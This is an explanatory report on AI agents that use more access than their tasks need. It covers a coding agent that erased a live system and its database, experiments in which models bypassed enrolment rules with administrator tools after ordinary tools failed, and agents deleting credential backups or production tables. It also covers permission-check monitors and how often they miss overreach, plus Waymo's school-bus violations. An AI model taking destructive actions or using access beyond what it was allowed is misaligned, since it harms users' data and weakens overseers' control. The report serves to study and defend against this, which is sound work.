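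User error and an agent's action can also combine, as in Nolan's account of the engineer Alexey Grigorev, who was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. He had made a setup mistake on his new laptop, so the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove, and it erased the live system and its database. Grigorev wrote that he had let the agent both make and execute the changes, which removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. Somebody reading the planned deletions might have stopped them.

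Even if people and agents can make the same mistake, they may make it at different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers using a role would wrongly delete a live environment in one repair out of 2,000, and an agent in one out of 200. Over 1,000 repairs a year, engineers would average 0.5 wrongful deletions and the agent 5. Removing the permission to delete would prevent both. If some repairs require that permission, giving the role to the agent instead of engineers would lead to ten times as many wrongful deletions.

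Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that such incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register, excerpted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, noted that the company had provided no data for an independent analysis. A useful comparison would count incidents per change on similar systems, with and without AI tools.

On the available evidence, the agent chose to carry out the deletion, and the excessive role allowed it to. "User error" is also a narrow description of how the agent came to have that role. If the Financial Times is right, AWS gave its agents their operators' permissions and left a way to change production without a second approval. One engineer's mistake could not have caused this outage without those arrangements, so the outage counts as a design failure even if Amazon's account is correct.

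### The dispute over later outages

Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed again in March 2026, this time about Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four severe incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that the reference was removed before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, had acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

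On 11 March, Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. That failure explains why the damage was so large, but the tool's bad advice contributed to the error.

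Part of the dispute comes from counting different things. Amazon's reply covers about a week of outages, while the internal document described a trend over several months. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code", and would naturally include an engineer acting on an AI tool's advice. The published reports do not show whether somebody deleted the reference because it was wrong or because it was accurate but embarrassing.

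The approval rules are also disputed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the Financial Times' report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Yet The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, citing reports on internal documents, describes temporary restrictions on about 335 critical retail systems. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* lists two-person reviews of code changes among them. Amazon's denial is compatible with these restrictions if the reviews applied to every change to those systems, with or without AI.

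Such a rule would match AWS's response to the Cost Explorer outage, which required peer review regardless of the tool the engineer used. Amazon similarly emphasized results over tools when it revised its guideline for software engineers in October 2026. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, presented the outcome as most important. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reported that the guideline now puts results for customers ahead of how much AI an engineer uses.

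## Experiments on how agents use excess access, and on ways to narrow it

In experiments, researchers can measure how often agents use more power than a task needs by giving many agents the same simulated tasks and changing one condition at a time. The records on PocketOS and Amazon cannot show how often this happens.

### How often agents choose a needlessly powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven language models on 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. For each task the agent had six tools, three with ordinary access and three with more than the task needed, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip validation. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task on its own, so that no agent would need the extra access.

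The agent had up to five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", but the second worked. Powerful tools worked on the first call. The researchers counted a task as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary tool.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, a user asked for a student to be enrolled in a biology course. Another small Qwen model tried the advisers' enrolment tool and got an error message with an instruction to retry, but it switched to an administrator tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

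Errors account for much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. PocketOS's agent likewise used a powerful token after a credential error.

The ordinary tools always recover in this experiment, so persisting with them is always the right choice. Real services can stay down for hours, and an employee with administrator rights might well use those rights during such an outage. Yang and colleagues did not test people, so their results cannot show whether Amazon is right to claim that a person could have made the same mistake as its agent. The tools were also simulated, and real tasks often require combining several tools.

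General safety training did not reliably help. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from completing legitimate tasks with no more access than they need. Training Qwen3-8B on that skill worked better. Rewarding it for finishing with ordinary tools and penalising it for switching to more privileged ones too early cut its over-privileged rate to 27.0%. However, the training tasks followed the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

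An agent can also overreach with an ordinary tool. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that contained two project files, two pieces of junk and an old backup of login credentials. Three of the four deleted the backup. A less powerful tool would not have helped, because the job required deleting files.

### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

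The agents in these tests had to infer each tool's power from its name and description. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 tasks on eight models with labels that stated each tool's power, such as "administer, cost 8/10". They also tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after errors, both alone and with the labels. As a control, they used labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time.

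Response times did not lower the over-privileged rate on any model. Privilege labels lowered it on every model that had much room to improve, by up to 19.3 percentage points. But the original measure doesn't count use of the powerful tool after the agent has tried all three ordinary tools, even though a second call to any of them would work. With labels alone, most models mainly delayed using the powerful tool.

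Qwen3.5-397B's attempts to publish an article show the difference. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and used a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors and used the same powerful one. The original measure counts this run as a success. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and the retry succeeded.

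The table compares the seven models that both teams tested. "Help" means labels and the instruction together. The last two columns give the share of tasks that the agent completed without any powerful tool.

| Model | Over-privileged, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged, rerun without help | Over-privileged, rerun with help | Safely completed without help | Safely completed with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
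| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

An agent can have a low over-privileged rate without finishing its task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is arguably what PocketOS's agent should have done, but here it counts as an unfinished task. Llama often called tools that did not exist, and did so more often with labels, so part of its apparent improvement comes from failing to finish tasks.

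In the rerun, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of tasks when no tool returned an error. The high headline rates therefore reflect how agents recover from errors more than how they behave when their tools work. The rates may not be fixed properties of the models, because the two results for Llama differed widely and each condition was run only once.

The labels in the rerun separated ordinary tools from powerful ones perfectly, which real labels would not. Training might make such guidance more effective. As Parkinson and colleagues note, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that a similar instruction helped a small model more after it was trained on such tasks. But neither labels nor written instructions prevent an agent from using a tool it can reach.

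### Why least privilege is harder for agents

Ordinary programs often have too much access as well. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting service GitHub, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. A developer can at least remove the permissions that a workflow's fixed steps do not use, but nobody knows an agent's steps in advance.

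Suppose a developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a common type of broad token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the developer can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. If the developer then asks it to fix a failing build, it needs to write code, and the task after that may involve another repository. A token limited to what the summary requires would prevent the assistant from fixing the build, but a token that covers all three tasks gives it more access than any one task requires.

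Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An agent might need to read customer records to investigate a bug, and to post on a public forum to ask the software's makers for help. With both permissions, it could paste a customer's details into the public question because they illustrate the bug. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviews of one permission at a time overlook such combinations, especially when they arise between agents. If one agent writes to a file that another reads, the first can influence actions it has no permission to take. Parisel proposes mapping these connections and counting everything an agent could indirectly affect, but has only illustrated the method on an example.

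An agent may be able to approve access that it does not hold. For example, a help-desk agent might be unable to open payroll files but able to add employees to the group that can. Its own permissions look modest, but one mistaken approval would expose the files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a related near miss among the company's staff. When an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check detected the mismatch.

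Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions, because two sets may each be enough for a task while each allows something the other does not. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), this happens in about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2% of tasks on Google's equivalent. A simple privilege score can hide the choice between such sets. For example, Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that covers 355 operations and one that covers 11.

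### Where access can be narrowed

One simulated task was to change an employee's manager in a personnel system. A company could limit the agent at several points during the task.

The company can show the agent only the tool that edits personnel records and hide those that write directly to the database, so the agent cannot pick one of them by mistake. But someone has to predict which tools the task needs, and if they leave out a necessary one, the agent cannot finish.

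A separate program can check each tool call before it runs. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that permission should be decided at this point, because the specific action, the person who asked for it and the current rules are all known. A token that a company issues at the start grants permission before anyone knows what the agent will do.

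A rule can limit the arguments an agent passes to a tool as well as which tools it can call. Permission to edit personnel records covers every employee and every field, but a tighter rule could allow changes only to the "manager" field of one named employee. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes Progent, a system that enforces rules on both tool names and arguments. Such rules are dependable within their scope, but a permitted call can still rest on outdated information. For example, an agent with all the permissions it needs to prepare a medication order may be working from last week's medication list.

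**Returned data.** The personnel system can return an employee's name and current manager without their salary or medical leave. The agent then cannot accidentally copy those details into an email. This also reduces harmful combinations of data, because the agent never receives the sensitive details.

**Delegation.** If the agent asks a second agent to notify the new manager, the second agent needs permission to send one message and no access to personnel records. Surapani and colleagues say that authority should only shrink as agents pass it along. Delegated instructions also need checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so an action the user never requested can look authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction before handing it over.

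Operating systems can also restrict the files, network connections and administrator rights available to any program an agent starts. *Permission Denied* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how much such restrictions reduce coding agents' success and raise their costs.

### Permissions computed for each task

Writing narrow permission rules by hand for every task would take too long, so some researchers have tried to automate the process. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that sets an agent's permissions before the agent starts work. The system begins with every permission the user's department may have. A small language model then reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. Finally, fixed rules remove forbidden combinations.

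Noyan used 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments, 500 to train the model and 100 to test it. Each of the 15 permissions had a weight from 1 to 3 based on its risk, for a total of 31 points. Compared with granting every permission, department limits alone reduced the weight granted by 27.9%. Adding the model's predictions increased the reduction to 84.4%.

That is close to the maximum possible reduction of about 86%, because the tasks need some permissions. With the model alone, each task kept 4.89 of the 31 points on average, of which 0.53 were unnecessary, so the tasks needed at least 4.36 points on average.

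However, 23 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% figure does not reflect this, because removing a necessary permission raises it as much as removing an unnecessary one. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted, averaged across permission types, should be necessary. No setting of the model met both conditions. The strictest setting denied a needed permission in 27% of tasks, and the most lenient in 16%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied a needed permission in only 11% of tasks at its standard setting, but granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42%.

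The fixed rules had no effect while the model was working. Noyan also tested the rules without the model, applying them to each department's full set of permissions, and they blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. One rule removes web access from any agent that can read uploaded files. Because every department has permission to read uploaded files, the rule stopped 28 data-analysis tasks that needed the web but no uploaded file. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply when an agent actually tries to use both permissions.

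No agent carried out any of these tasks, so the 84.4% measures access removed, not accidents prevented. The training and test tasks came from the same departments of the same fictional company, so predictions for a real company could be worse. According to Zabolotnii, a separate study found that leading models left out necessary permissions and included unused or sensitive ones when working out what a task required.

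### Permissions that change during the task

A set of permissions based on the task description cannot adapt when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs something else. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose letting the agent start with very little and borrow more for short periods. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and when the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is:

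cost per minute = s × total power of the borrowed permissions

Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a combination the company forbids. In the paper's example, that combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change something outside. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the third.

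Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It already reads public comments, which count as untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second element, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Borrowing both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. If the agent instead reads for 6 minutes to find the fault and then borrows write access for 6 minutes, at 14 units a minute including the surcharge, it uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units and holds write access for 6 minutes instead of 20.

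This handles changing tasks better than Noyan's system does but has much less evidence behind it. The repair is an illustration with parameters its authors chose, and nobody has measured how many real tasks the budget would block. The proposal also assumes agents will respond to visible prices. The rerun of the 544 tasks only partly supports this assumption, because labels with costs mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The rerun did not test an enforced budget, which might have more effect.

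Granting access for only a short time also does little to prevent damage that happens quickly. PocketOS's agent needed only nine seconds, so six minutes of access would have been enough. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore recommend that a company forbid irreversible actions or require a person's approval each time.

### Whether people read approval prompts

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. These rates alone are weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

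Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more direct. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which repeated prompts wear down attention.

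The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing permission prompts with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But data from ordinary use is consistent with the experiment, since users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans Claude showed them. People seem to consider one substantial decision more carefully than a stream of small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

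Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who switched them off because the approval prompts slowed them down. Their agents could also reach production databases, and two of the agents deleted tables there. The deletions did no harm because the tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, but nothing in the setup would have protected an important table. Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security company, recommend read-only access to production by default, with approval required only for actions that have serious consequences.

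Human review also requires enough reviewers with time to do it. Zabolotnii proposes that if no qualified reviewer can respond before the deadline, the system should postpone or stop the action and never approve it automatically.

### A worked trade-off between missed mistakes and blocked work

Claude Code's automated check catches more overreaching actions when it is stricter, but it also blocks more harmless ones. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check then reviews them. Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees, and missed overreach on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the second check reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised missed overreach to 17%.

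Suppose a company gives its agents 200 tasks of 50 actions each, and 10 of the 10,000 actions are serious mistakes. The number of mistakes is invented, and the last row assumes that wrongful blocks occur independently across actions.

| Outcome | Filter alone | Filter and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes stopped, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
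| Tasks with at least one wrongful block, out of 200 | 198 | 36 |

The filter alone stops about one more mistake but interrupts about 160 more tasks. Those interruptions aren't worthwhile if the mistakes are badly formatted files. The company might accept them if a mistake could erase a customer database, or it could use the filter alone just for deletions. The choice also depends on how common mistakes are. With 100 mistakes instead of 10, the filter alone would stop about ten more of them for roughly the same number of interruptions.

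A wrongful block does not usually end a task in Claude Code. The agent gets a refusal and tries another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. If no one is available, the session ends.

The estimate of missed mistakes is rough because it is based on only 52 cases, which are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Outside tests may also give worse results. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) cites a stress test by Ji and colleagues in which one product's automatic mode approved most of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

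In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. Explicitly stating what the agent may do should reduce such errors, and the paper that cites Ji and colleagues reports this improvement in its title.

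For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. Reviewers may read such requests more carefully if they see few others, but Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

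## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses (Waymo, 2025 and 2026)

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had recalled its software a month earlier because its cars kept passing stopped school buses. The record points more strongly to a faulty software update and, in January, to a person's wrong answer than to conditions missing from the system's training.

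### Reports, inquiry and recall

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on its side, called a stop arm. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped.

A media report from Atlanta led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to open an inquiry on 17 October 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car with no safety driver approached the right side of a school bus from a side street on 22 September and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near students who were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

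Most of the public evidence comes from Austin, where all 519 of the school district's buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass illegally. The district found 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in footage from 19 August to 14 November, according to Hoodline's *Austin schools blast Waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025). The district's transport director said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

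Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had happened since. Carrier Management (2025) reported that in one incident the lawyer described, a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to stop operating during those hours.

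The five November violations are limited evidence against the fix, because the cars involved may still have been running the old software. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the update reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The district's footage ended on 14 November, so all five violations happened during the rollout.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. No car had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already installed the update. The recall mainly put the defect and the remedy on the public record.

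### The update that caused the autumn violations

According to the recall filing, the behaviour came from a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the path, overriding the rule that protects children getting off the bus.

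Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while analysing a rise in illegal passes. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to release a fix outside the usual schedule. With the new software, staying still for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm takes priority over getting out of the way. The release also included other changes to behaviour around school buses that are not specified in the filing.

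The August release may not explain every violation. The district had counted 19 violations by 14 November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven violations may have had another cause. The district's count starts in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Any violation from that week happened before most cars had the faulty release.

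Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, asks whether the cars had been passing stopped school buses all along or, if the behaviour was new, how it got through Waymo's testing (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The filing supports the possibility that the behaviour was new. The date of each incident and the software version of the car involved would show whether that explains all the incidents, and NHTSA requested both in December (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

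### The event of 12 January 2026

Every car had the update by 17 November, so violations after that date cannot be due to old software. A Reuters story archived in the AI Incident Database reports a violation on 1 December. By mid-January, the district's total had reached 24.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate, has reconstructed the 12 January violation from video. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. on East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.

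The Waymo car, with nobody inside, was coming the other way and stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

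Six vehicles therefore passed the bus illegally, five of them ordinary passenger cars, presumably with human drivers. Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing traffic prompted the car's query to the agent. The NTSB gives only the order of events, so it is unclear whether the other drivers influenced the software or the agent.

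### How a fallback that depends on a person can fail

Waymo classes its software as Level 4, meaning it does all of the driving within its operational design domain (the conditions it is meant for) and no person has to be ready to take over. If something fails, the car has to come to a safe stop by itself. East Oltorf Street on a clear, dry morning was almost certainly within Waymo's domain, since Waymo was running driverless cars there. NHTSA's definition of a domain includes time-of-day limits, so the school district was in effect asking Waymo to exclude certain hours from its domain.

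Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. Waymo described its system in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026. Markey's office published the letter in one file with other companies' replies, including Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a maker of self-driving trucks. When a Waymo car sends a question, an available agent answers it, usually within seconds, and the car's software then uses or rejects the answer. The agents do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars.

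Waymo's letter describes two sensible safeguards. A car that loses its connection looks for a place to pull over, and a car can reject an unsafe suggestion. In Waymo's example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected an approaching cyclist. Neither safeguard works well against a wrong answer to a factual question. On 12 January the connection was fine, and the car had little basis for overruling the agent on the question it had sent.

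The car was also already in the safest position available, because it had stopped and only needed to wait for the stop arms to fold back. Asking for help led it to leave that position. The car presumably asks so that it doesn't block traffic by waiting indefinitely for a parked bus with a faulty light. But the software should need stronger evidence to drive on than to stay, since leaving too early could kill a child and waiting too long would waste only some minutes.

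Asking a second agent would be one way to require that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars ask agents about 1,000 buses whose signals are on, and that the agents wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time. That would produce an average of 10 illegal passes. If two agents had to agree before a car moved, and their errors were independent, the average would fall to 0.1. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both agents would see the same images and a poor camera angle could mislead both.

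The wording of the question may also have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off, and asking two separate questions would avoid this ambiguity. NTSB's account leaves out what the agent could see and how recent the images were. If the images came from before the arms swung out, the answer might have been correct when the agent looked but wrong a few seconds later.

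### Was this an out-of-distribution failure?

A stopped school bus is unlikely to have been an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data. School buses are on American roads every school day, and Waymo had written features specifically for them. In many of the incidents the car slowed or stopped first, so it had recognised something that required caution. Violations also increased after a software change, with no change in the buses themselves.

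Some of the scenes may still have been unusual. The car in Atlanta came from a side street, so the bus was across its path instead of ahead of it. Koopman adds that a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He would expect such exceptions to cause trouble for a system that uses end-to-end machine learning, in which a model learns to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. He does not claim that this caused the violations.

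It is plausible that the software misread the signals in some cases. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", apparently to check that the cars recognised the lights on different buses. If one type of light was scarce in the training data, the misreading would reflect a gap inside the design domain, like the rare European traffic sign that a detector never learns. The car's question on 12 January is weaker evidence of a misreading than it looks, because Waymo wrote in its letter that cars may ask for help even when they could proceed confidently.

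The best-supported explanation for the autumn violations is a wrong rule. Waymo gave this diagnosis itself, though it is embarrassing for the company, and it explains why a car would stop correctly and then set off again. More exactly, Waymo's software had the wrong priority between two reasonable rules, and the error did no visible harm until the August release changed the predictions those rules received. This is a maintenance defect because Waymo's own update caused the change, though the change could also be called a distribution shift inside the software.

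Human error clearly contributed on 12 January, because the answer was false. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates this in its headline, since NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The design of the question and the software's decision to act on the answer may also have been causes. For the other violations after the fix, the public record does not support any one of these explanations over the others.

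### Testing whether the repair worked

Engineers can test a driving fix by feeding the sensor data from an earlier incident into the new software and checking whether the car would now stay stopped. This tests known incidents directly, but a recording is only useful until the new software behaves differently. If the original car set off after four seconds and the new software keeps waiting, the recording doesn't show what a waiting car's cameras would have captured next.

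Simulation fills this gap by generating the rest of the scene. Engineers can also vary the scene, for example by moving the bus or adding a child who crosses late. The results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave. This is a particular weakness here because the August fault came from predictions about other road users.

Tests with real buses avoid unrealistic lights and stop arms. In early December, the Austin district let Waymo use a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Ekbatani reports that Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

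A short test can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose each of the two cars met a stopped bus every two minutes, for a total of 240 encounters in four hours. If the software wrongly drives on in 1 out of 100 encounters, the chance of no errors in the whole test is 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%, so the engineers would probably discover the fault. If it does so in 1 out of 1,000, the chance is 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 79%, and they would probably miss it. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an error.

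That calculation assumes that the encounters in the car park resemble those on the street. On East Oltorf Street, four other cars had passed the bus before the Waymo car moved, and an agent in another state made the decisive mistake. A test of the driving software alone would not have included the agent, and a replay of the autumn incidents would have done so only if the cars had asked for help in those too.

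Waymo's recall filing mentions only "successful validation" before the rollout and gives no error rate or number of test drives or simulations. In an information request, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe every relevant test and simulation, including the criteria and results. Those details would show whether Waymo had tested only for the August fault or for illegal passing in general.

### The recall query of November 2026

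On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the fix in an earlier recall was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the fix, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

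Unlike NHTSA's count, the figures from Austin do not show most incidents occurring after the software fix. The school district counted 19 violations before 17 November 2025 and five from then until mid-January. NHTSA may know of many later incidents, or of incidents that only Waymo recorded. It may also count incidents differently, because its summary lists just eight citations from Austin and keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

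Even if a clear majority of the incidents happened after the fix, the number per mile could have fallen a lot, because the period after the fix was longer and the fleet had grown. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week by February 2026, about twice as many as in October. The table combines those distances with invented numbers of incidents and school weeks.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
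|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 30 |
| School weeks | 9 | 30 |
| Miles per week | 2 million | 4 million |
| Incidents per million miles | 1.11 | 0.25 |

In this example, 60% of the incidents happen after the fix, although the rate has fallen by more than three quarters. The fix could have removed the August fault but left other causes in place. To tell whether it did this or had no effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period. It requested those numbers in December 2025.

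Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. This could be true even if NHTSA is right, because the later incidents may have happened mostly between November and March. But schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Austin has cameras on every bus, while Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. The lack of citations is therefore good evidence of improvement in Austin during term, but much weaker evidence elsewhere.

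NTSB was still investigating in November 2026. Koopman had expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Human drivers and Waymo's safety record

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. If about half of these fall between August and mid-January, Waymo's 24 violations were roughly 0.7% of the total for that period. Waymo's cars therefore did worse than the average driver only if they made up less than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, which would require Waymo's share of this traffic to be about 0.07%, or one vehicle in 1,500.

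Koopman also argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Waymo's fleet drives more miles in a week than a person does in a lifetime. His better argument is that every Waymo car with the same software can repeat the same mistake until engineers correct it. By contrast, he reports that only about 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again.

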